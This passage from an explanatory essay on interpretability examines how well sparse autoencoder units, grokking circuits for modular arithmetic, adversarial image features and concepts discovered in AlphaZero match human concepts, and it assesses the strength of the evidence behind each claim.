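An SAE can also lose a general unit altogether and keep only more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. Suppose a dictionary has one unit for punctuation in general and one each for commas, full stops and question marks, so that each mark activates two units. If the three specific directions each include the punctuation direction, the general unit is redundant. Dropping it reduces the active units per mark from two to one and frees a dictionary entry.

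Chanin and colleagues found one SAE with separate units for upper-case *L* and lower-case *l*. This kind of splitting does less harm than absorption, because people can easily recognise the separate units and combine them into the general concept. Splitting may also reverse as dictionaries grow, since Peng and colleagues found that some general units returned in their largest dictionaries.

Merging combines features that people keep apart into a single unit. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of objects in three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six units, one for each colour and each shape, needs two units to represent a blue square, while a dictionary of nine units, one for each combination, needs only one. If all nine combinations are equally common, an ideal code takes log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, per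 object with either dictionary. Merging therefore makes the code sparser without making an ideal description any shorter. It also requires more units, 400 instead of 40 for 20 colours and 20 shapes, so larger dictionaries leave more room for it.

### Dictionaries that are too small, and the wrong number of active units

Small dictionaries can also distort concepts, by mixing features that occur together. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained a single-unit SAE on data with two features. The first feature occurred in 25 per cent of items, and the second occurred in a fifth of those items and in no others. Ideally, the unit would represent only the first feature. Instead, its direction contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first.

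The mixture has a lower average squared error than a pure unit. A pure unit makes no error on the 20 per cent of items with only the first feature, but an error of 1 on the 5 per cent with both, for an average of 0.050. The best mixture makes an error of about 0.05 on the first group and 0.55 on the second, for an average of 0.038. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't favour the pure unit, because both units are active on the same items. If two features occur together less often than chance would predict, the unit for one includes a negative amount of the other.

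To look for this "hedging" in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 units to a trained dictionary and continued training. If the old units had contained parts of the new features, their directions should shift as the new units took over those parts. They measured this shift and subtracted the shift along 64 random directions. In dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 units on Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse at 4,096 units and below, but it never reached zero. In one case, part of the direction of a new unit for stylesheet links came from an old unit for *rel*, the HTML attribute that such links use.

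Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow and hedging gets worse as they shrink, so changing the size alone can't remove both.

The number of active units also affects how well an SAE's units match concepts. In the first-letter study, Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs with few active units had letter units that were usually right when active but missed many words starting with their letter. SAEs with many active units missed fewer of these words, but their letter units were active on more words that started with other letters. The average F-score was highest at about 25 to 50 active units in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second.

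This probably happens because a tight limit on active units forces out whatever reduces the error least, and a word's first letter is a minor part of what the model represents about it. A loose limit lets units activate when their concept is absent if doing so slightly reduces the error. No single limit suits every concept, since rare letters such as *z* did best with the fewest active units. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues point out in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) that the fixed number of active units in TopK SAEs suits data in which every concept needs the same number of dimensions.

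### Taking one dictionary apart with another

Leask and colleagues tested whether an SAE could provide a "canonical" set of units, one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They first added units from a larger SAE to a smaller one trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Units without a close counterpart in the smaller SAE, such as one for "make sure", tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had left out some information. Of the 1,536 units in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half its size. The remaining units mostly repeated what the smaller SAE already represented, and some resembled several of its units at once, as they would if they had merged those units.

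They then trained a second SAE on the directions of the first SAE's 49,152 units. The second SAE has 2,304 units and represents each direction using about 4 of them.

| Unit in the first SAE | Some of its parts in the second SAE |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, words starting with a capital E |
| Rugby | Sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R |
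| Android | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

As a check, a language model read the descriptions of a unit's parts and picked the unit's own description from five options. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The second SAE's units also resembled those of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. Leask and colleagues concluded that no dictionary size gives a canonical set of units, and that researchers should choose a size to suit their task.

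There is strong evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, but weaker evidence that the units of large ones are composites. The second SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions of those units, and the wrong options in the matching test were random units, so a rough resemblance was enough to find the right answer. A composite can also still be a concept, since people have a concept of Einstein as well as of scientists. But "words starting with a capital E" is an odd component for a concept of Einstein, and it is what we would expect absorption to leave behind.

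This conclusion is compatible with the persistence Peng and colleagues found, since units from a small dictionary could reappear in larger dictionaries alongside new and merged units.

### Days, years and temperatures

Every feature discussed so far has been a single direction, but some concepts seem to need more than one. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied such concepts by giving Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as outdoor temperature, and mapping the activations. The days of the week formed a circle and the years a helix, while temperatures lay in order along a line that curved in places. They call these smooth shapes concept manifolds. When they gradually shifted the activations along the temperature shape, the probabilities of words such as *freezing*, *chilly* and *hot* changed smoothly,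 which is good evidence that the model uses this shape.

A circle lies in a plane, so two coordinates are enough to describe any point on it. But an SAE's activations can't be negative, so covering the plane with horizontal and vertical directions takes four units: right, left, up and down. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with the first day directly to the right of the centre. Both of these dictionaries rebuild the days exactly:

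| Dictionary | Units | Average number active | Average total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, left, up, down | 4 | 1.86 | 1.27 |
| One unit for each day | 7 | 1 | 1 |

If the dictionary has three spare entries, using a separate unit for each day scores better on the compression objective. These units match the human concepts Monday, Tuesday and so on, but no unit represents position in the week. The weekly cycle appears only in how the seven directions are arranged.

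Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways to represent such a shape. In compact capture, a small fixed group of units covers all of it, like the four directions above. In shattering, separate units cover separate pieces, like the seven days. In dilution, many overlapping units each cover part of the shape, and no small group covers the whole.

Researchers at Goodfire trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on Llama, with 32,768 or 65,536 units, and kept those that explained more than about 85 per cent of the variance. For each shape that a concept forms in Llama's activations, they added the most useful units one at a time and measured how well the group rebuilt the shape. Accuracy kept improving well after the units outnumbered the shape's dimensions, so these SAEs were diluting the shapes by spreading them across extra units. Most of the SAEs represented calendar years with some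 units that tracked the last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others that tracked the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's shorter account of the study, describes two units at opposite ends of the temperature range, one for cold weather and one for extreme heat.

The number of active units also affected the result here. In a test on artificial data, the researchers mixed four shapes at a time from a collection of 48 and allowed between 3 and 25 active units. Compact capture was best with about 4 active units and worsened with fewer or more. That number is surprisingly low, because most of the shapes need two or three dimensions each, so fully capturing four shapes should take more than four units.

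Dilution could also explain some of the disagreement between SAEs trained on the same model. When Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs, the directions of their units agreed only weakly, but the SAEs arranged the points on any given shape in much the same way. The SAEs had divided the same curve in different places. Comparing single units with "temperature" would then show no match, even though a group of units contains the whole scale.

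The researchers looked for such groups without labels, using a statistical model of which units tend to be active together and which exclude each other. The model recovered groups for temperature and colour, and one they hadn't looked for, about uncertainty in scientific measurements. However, their comparison of grouping methods used only three units for each of three concepts. They describe grouping as a workaround until SAEs can learn whole shapes directly.

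### Nested dictionaries and their limits

Matryoshka SAEs change the training objective to discourage absorption. Bussmann and colleagues trained a dictionary of 65,536 units in which the first 2,048 also had to reconstruct the activations on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on through five nested sizes. Suppose the "starts with S" unit is among the first 2,048 and the *short* unit is not. If the "starts with S" unit doesn't activate on *short*, the smallest dictionary makes an error that none of its other units can correct.

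| With about 40 active units | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Units needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

This is a large improvement for a small loss of accuracy, although training took about 50 per cent longer. The method also worked on a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 units trained on that model had one unit for female words, including *she*, *girl* and *Lily*. In a version with 1,000 units, the corresponding unit did not activate on *Lily*, which had its own unit. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 units had a *Lily* unit too, but its general unit still activated on *Lily*.

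However, the inner dictionaries are small, which causes hedging. *Feature Hedging* points out that the two distortions pull in opposite directions. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to what activates the general unit, while absorption subtracts it. Chanin and colleagues therefore reduced the inner dictionaries' influence by giving each one 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This version beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on probing and splitting, and still did well on absorption. But they showed that a single weight can't always balance the two distortions for every pair of features.

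Nesting doesn't solve the other problems. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful features across training runs or sparsity levels. Matryoshka SAEs were among those that diluted days and years, and they recovered few of the true features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, which had no hierarchy.

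The evidence on absorption is also narrow, because it comes mostly from testing concepts for the 26 letters a word can start with. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a newer hierarchical design, uses the same test. First letters are convenient because the correct answers are certain, but a method that prevents absorption for "starts with S" might not prevent it for "sarcastic" or "illegal".

### Are human concepts summaries of sparse causes?

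Some critics think the problem is more fundamental than the training objective. They argue that a sparse code finds the many specific things that occur in the data, whereas human concepts are the variables people use to summarise those things.

In a hypothetical network that draws animals, the early layers read the request and set 50 variables, such as furriness, size and tail length, and the later layers draw whatever the variables specify. The later layers have no variable for "giraffe". With the right settings, they would draw a unicorn even if the training data contained none. Yet an SAE trained on those layers might well find one unit for giraffes, another for elephants and, with a larger dictionary, one for fat giraffes.

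A dictionary with one unit for each kind of animal can give a shorter description than the variables themselves, even though the network computes with none of its entries. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of animal, each always drawn with the same settings of 50 variables, and every number takes 7 bits. Sending all 50 variables takes 350 bits per drawing. Sending one unit and its activation takes about 17 bits, 10 to identify the unit and 7 for the activation. The dictionary itself takes 350,000 bits, so using it shortens the total description after about 1,050 drawings.

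One reply is that a language model performs many tasks, and few of them matter for any given text. An animal's height is irrelevant in the middle of a Latin sentence, so even a summary variable such as height is inactive most of the time, and a sparse code could find it. The dictionary also has to cover every task, so it may not have room for 1,000 animal entries. In that case, 50 reusable variables would be better.

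Results from real models partly support each side. Temperature fits the critics' account well, because the model's output follows a graded variable while the SAEs divide that variable into pieces such as cold weather and extreme heat. "Starts with S" fits the account badly, because ordinary SAEs find a unit that covers most of the concept even though it summarises thousands of words, and nested SAEs do better.

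Leask and colleagues compressed a dictionary's units a second time and got units such as "scientist" and "German", which look like the summaries the critics describe. But similar units appear in small SAEs trained directly on the model, so the same concept can be a sparse unit in one dictionary and a summary of units in another.

The critics' description of human concepts is also too narrow. "Giraffe" is a human concept, and a sparse one, since few texts mention giraffes. The critics' argument is most convincing for graded properties such as size, age and temperature, which can combine with almost anything.

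A more direct test, modeled on the unicorn example, would be to set a model's supposed summary variables to a combination that never occurs in its training data and check whether the output matches. The experiments that moved activations along the temperature shape come close to this, but they changed one quantity at a time and kept it within its usual range.

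## Learned structure that people have no concept for

A learned unit may match no human concept because the extraction method split a familiar concept in an unusual way, or because the model learned something real that people have never needed a word for. The best-documented cases of real but unnamed structure come from networks trained with labels or rewards, not from pure compression, so they may not show what compression alone would learn.

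### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add whole numbers modulo 113, that is, to keep only the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, labelled with the correct answers, and used weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The network soon got every training sum right but failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

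The trained network turns each number into an angle and adds by rotating. Addition modulo 7 is a smaller example. Each step of 1 is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees, so 5 and 4 become these angles:

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| 4 | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |

Two identities give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

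sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The results are −0.22 and 0.97, which belong to an angle of 102.9 degrees. That is two-sevenths of a turn, so 5 + 4 gives 2. To pick an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score of

cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w is the angle for one step. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With 113 numbers, a single rotation speed leaves some wrong answers almost tied with the right one. For example, one of the network's speeds is 14/113 of a turn per step. Eight steps make 112/113 of a turn, so an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network used five speeds: 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn per step. If the scores from all five are added with equal weight, the right answer gets 5 and no wrong answer gets more than 2.6.

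Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network relies on these rotations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output greatly increased the error, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70 per cent.

The network's method is interpretable, because mathematicians can describe it completely, but it doesn't match any way that people add. Although people add hours by moving round a clock face, nobody adds with five clocks running at different speeds.

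The labels determined what the network had to compute, and weight decay influenced how it did so. Without weight decay or a similar restriction, the networks never moved from memorising to the general method. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. Memorising takes larger weights with every extra sum, while a general method can handle extra sums without larger weights. With enough data, the general method can therefore produce equally confident answers from smaller weights. They predicted that a network that had learned the general method would return to memorising if trained further on a small enough set of sums, and it did.

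This is close to the minimum description length principle. Listing the answers to the roughly 3,830 training sums takes about 26,000 bits, at log₂ 113 (about 6.8) bits each, whereas a rule for computing them is the same length for 3,830 sums as for 100. Weight decay is related to compression but not identical to it, because it penalizes the size of a network's weights rather than the number of bits needed to describe them.

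Because 113 is prime, multiplying every number by a suitable constant turns any frequency into any other, so the task gives a network no reason to use frequency 14 rather than 15. Networks can also learn a different method, which Zhong and colleagues called "pizza", or several methods in parallel, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports. But the rotations appear in quite different systems too. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image generator given the numbers as pictures learned to add them with the same identities.

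### Patterns that people cannot see

Image classifiers can make mistakes after changes to a picture that are too small for people to notice. Researchers call these altered pictures adversarial examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of the changes affect features that really do help to identify what is in the picture. If f(x) is a feature's value for picture x, and the label y is +1 or −1, the feature is useful when

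E[y f(x)] ≥ ρ

for some ρ above 0. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an opponent makes the most damaging small change δ to each picture:

E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ above 0.

Suppose that each of 1,000 pixels is 0.02 higher than average in images of cats and 0.02 lower in images of dogs, while unrelated variation in a pixel is typically about 0.2. Nobody would see the difference, but the average of all the pixels identifies the animal more than 99.9 per cent of the time. This feature is useful but not robust, because an attacker can reverse the signal by shifting every pixel by 0.04, which nobody would see either.

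Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real pictures contain such features using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each picture, they chose a new class at random, altered the picture very slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it that class, and stored it with the new label. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new classifier on the altered pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels. They repeated the experiment with Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet.

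| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correctly labelled | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with each class always moved to the same wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The most surprising result is the 43.7 per cent in the last row. If every dog in the training set has the label "cat", a learner that relies on what people can see will label ordinary dogs as cats and score close to zero. The classifier must therefore have learned something from the invisible changes that also holds for ordinary pictures.

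Compression probably would not have produced these features, which the original classifier learned from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made training sets that contained only robust or only non-robust features and trained networks on them without labels. The networks learned by matching altered copies of a picture, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. The researchers then used a linear classifier to test what the networks had learned. Robust features worked nearly as well as ordinary pictures, while non-robust features were hardly usable.

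The cat and dog pictures suggest one reason. Knowing which animal is in the picture reduces the squared error in rebuilding a pixel by only about 1 per cent, from 0.0404 to 0.0400. A system that compresses pictures with some error therefore gains little by storing which animal is shown, even though that is the only information a cat-or-dog classifier needs.

Li and colleagues' conclusion that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning may go too far. They extracted the features from classifiers trained with labels, so their test would miss any features invisible to people that other networks learn for themselves. They also found that networks trained without labels on the robust pictures were still easy to fool, and that adversarial examples made for one kind of training hardly worked on networks trained another way, so unsupervised networks may well have unfamiliar features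 of their own.

Not every adversarial example depends on a useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes those that do from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge an earlier demonstration that some adversarial examples contain nothing a new classifier can learn from.

### Chess ideas from a self-taught program

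AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with only the game results as a reward. It never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be read from its activations. Familiar concepts may cover only part of what such programs learn. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent. The deeper layers may use less familiar concepts, or they may discard information the network no longer needs to choose a move.

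Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the unfamiliar part. Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation it preferred and some clearly worse ones, and recorded the network's activations, z⁺ and z⁻, at each step t. They then looked for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfied

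v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step.

The inequality needs a margin because a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy it. The resulting direction distinguishes the plan AlphaZero chose from those it rejected. To find advanced ideas, the researchers started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, close in strength, chose different moves.

Most of the vectors did not survive the next two filters.

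**Teachability.** For each vector, the researchers collected other positions in which it also separated the chosen plan from a worse one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. It trained on some of them and was tested on the rest. A vector passed only if this student learned more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

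To test each vector for novelty, the researchers tried to rebuild it from the main directions of activation in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in grandmasters' games. They kept the vector only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining vectors, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

An idea can pass the novelty filter even if grandmasters already understand it. The filter compares the positions that arise in two sets of games, as represented by AlphaZero's network, and grandmasters might rarely get the chance to play an idea they understand.

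Four grandmasters, all of whom had held a world championship title, then worked on puzzles for three or four concepts each. They solved one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for it, and then solved a new set on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
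| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The overall share of correct answers rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose the natural move of developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop from g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king slightly weaker, which makes a queen sacrifice for a knight and a bishop worthwhile several moves later. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. Provoking a weakness is a standard idea in chess, but the grandmaster missed this use of it. On new puzzles for the same concept, the grandmaster's score rose from 0 to 2 out of 4.

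The evidence that people learned specific concepts is only moderate. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if people solved more puzzles for 8 concepts, the same number for 3 and fewer for 2, an ordinary standard error across the 13 concepts can't be below about 0.3. With an error that large, the gain would still be unlikely to come from chance alone, but the estimate would be much less precise.

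A bigger weakness is that the grandmasters' test had no control group. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities, though they think players of this strength are less open to such priming. The test with the machine student compared concept positions with random ones. To make the same comparison with people, researchers would show some grandmasters AlphaZero's continuations from unrelated positions, then give everyone the same final puzzles.

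The researchers also couldn't say exactly what the puzzles for a concept had in common. These grandmasters may have been able to use the ideas before anyone could communicate about them. Freiesleben's definition of a human concept also requires that people can communicate about it.

### Units with a function but no topic

Language models also have units that make little sense when described by the texts that activate them. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) compares two roles a unit can have. A value-like unit carries a fixed piece of information, such as the country a city is in. A pointer-like unit supports an operation on whatever the current text supplies, much as a pointer in a computer program stores the location of a value instead of the value.

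In one copying task, a prompt contains random words such as "lamp river seven", followed later by "lamp river", and the model has to continue with "seven". A unit that helps with this copying may activate on prompts that share no words or subject, so a list of the prompts that activate it most strongly would look meaningless.

The researchers removed one unit at a time from dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B and recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed in many contexts. Few units had the same effect in every context. The effects of value-like units more often varied along a small number of directions, while those of pointer-like units were mostly scattered.

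A copying unit would be expected to have scattered effects. Removing it might lower the score of "seven" in one prompt and of "carpet" in the next. If 1,000 prompts all have different answers, averaging across them shrinks the change for each answer to a thousandth of its size in its own prompt, so a search for a fixed effect would find almost nothing. But removing the unit always lowers the score of whichever word the model should copy, so its function stays the same.

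The researchers selected units for the two roles in different ways, which weakens the comparison. For pointer-like units, they looked for those repeatedly active when the model performed a task correctly, and found between 4 and 78 per task. For value-like units, they used a trained mask, which in one dictionary selected 12,900 of about 65,000 units for the country a city is in. A fifth of a dictionary is unlikely to be specifically about that, so some of the difference between the roles may come from the selection methods.

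The model learned to copy by being trained to predict the next word, and sparse compression then separated out the units. The unit seemed strange because it was described by the inputs that trigger it. People can easily describe it as copying once they look at what it does.

### Searching for unknown concepts and naming them

Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in 2025 that sparse dictionaries are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. If researchers already know the concept, they can label examples and train a classifier, which often works better than a dictionary. When they don't know what to look for, they have nothing to label, but a dictionary can give them candidate concepts. They can then check which candidates predict an outcome they care about, such as whether people click on a headline.

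If researchers test 10,000 units, about 500 would appear to predict the outcome at the usual 5 per cent significance level even if none did, so they have to confirm any discovery on separate data. A discovery may also be a new fact about an existing concept rather than a new concept. For example, a unit for headlines that withhold a key detail might reveal an unknown reason for clicks, but people have long had the concept of such headlines. The same is probably true of most discoveries that come with a plain-English description.

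Hewitt and colleagues propose coining words for concepts that plain English does not cover. Researchers add a new word to a model's vocabulary and use examples of the concept to adjust only that word's vector. They can then use the word in ordinary instructions. In the first demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made them more varied.

These demonstrations show that a new word can control a model. Because people already have concepts of length and variety, the demonstrations don't test whether a new word can give people an unfamiliar concept. Showing that it can would also require a person to learn the word from examples and use it correctly in new cases, as the grandmasters tried to do with chess plans that had no names.

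### Telling a new concept from a bad extraction

Before treating a unit as a new concept, researchers need to rule out that a poor extraction method produced it. For example, earlier studies found that networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime used nearly all the frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that those studies had used a transform suited to addition. With the transform suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies matter.

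The network turns multiplication into addition by using exponents. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. The exponents for 2 and 6 are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, so the product of 2 and 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, because 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. The network adds the exponents with rotations, as before.

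The old description could have passed many tests, since a wide spread of frequencies would presumably appear in every run and removing them would presumably do damage. A description with far fewer parts exposed the mistake. Testing should therefore start with a search for a shorter description, followed by four further tests.

The structure should be stable, meaning that it returns when researchers change the random seed, the training data or the dictionary size. The uninterpretable dimensions specific to one image model are suspect for this reason. Stability alone isn't enough, though, because absorption can also be stable. Only the claimed structure has to return. For example, the claim that networks do modular addition by rotation doesn't require them to use frequency 14 every time.

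**Held-out prediction.** Structure that researchers find in one set of data should also work on another. The relabelled pictures pass this test well. A classifier trained on their invisible changes could recognise ordinary photographs, which would not happen if the changes only exploited a blind spot in one network's weights.

A causal test checks whether changing only the unit changes the output as predicted. Freiesleben notes that when researchers removed units that seemed to represent a class of object, accuracy on that class fell by only about 8 per cent on average. For a pointer-like unit, researchers have to predict which word will change in each context, because averaging over contexts would hide the effect.

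**Teachability.** Someone who studies examples of a concept should do better on new ones than someone who has had equal practice on unrelated examples. Researchers can first run this test on a second network, as they did with earlier versions of AlphaZero, to rule out candidates with less effort than testing people. A concept that people fail to learn can still be real, because some patterns are too faint for anyone to see, such as a shift of 0.02 across 1,000 pixels. Teachability therefore shows whether people can acquire a concept, and the other tests are needed to show whether it is real.

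### What agreement with human concepts would imply

Some philosophers believe in natural kinds, categories such as the chemical elements that exist in the world whatever people's goals are. The philosopher W. V. Quine thought that people are born with a sense of similarity that helps them find such kinds. According to Freiesleben, if networks trained only on a prediction task developed the same concepts as people, that would suggest that people also form their concepts by solving complex prediction tasks, without needing an innate ability to find natural kinds.

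The argument requires networks that didn't get the concepts from people, which rules out language models and most image classifiers. AlphaZero is a much better case because it developed many familiar chess concepts from the results of its own games. Its agreement with human players supports the view that a task can lead different learners to the same concepts. But because people invented the rules of chess, the agreement is not evidence that those concepts are natural kinds.

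Disagreement between networks and people would not refute natural kinds either, since each might miss some that the other has found. Freiesleben also allows that human concepts may be just social conventions.

Freiesleben speculates that, for prediction alone, the useful concepts people don't use probably outnumber the ones they do. This is almost certainly true if every mixture of size and brightness counts as a concept. The claim is much more interesting if it covers only structures that pass the tests above, but nobody has counted those.

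Most of Freiesleben's evidence comes from networks trained with labels. Freiesleben expects unsupervised networks, especially those that generate data, to represent concepts better, since producing a picture takes a richer set of concepts than classifying it. Li and colleagues' results fit that expectation, because non-robust features were enough to classify pictures but were of little use to networks that had to reconstruct them.
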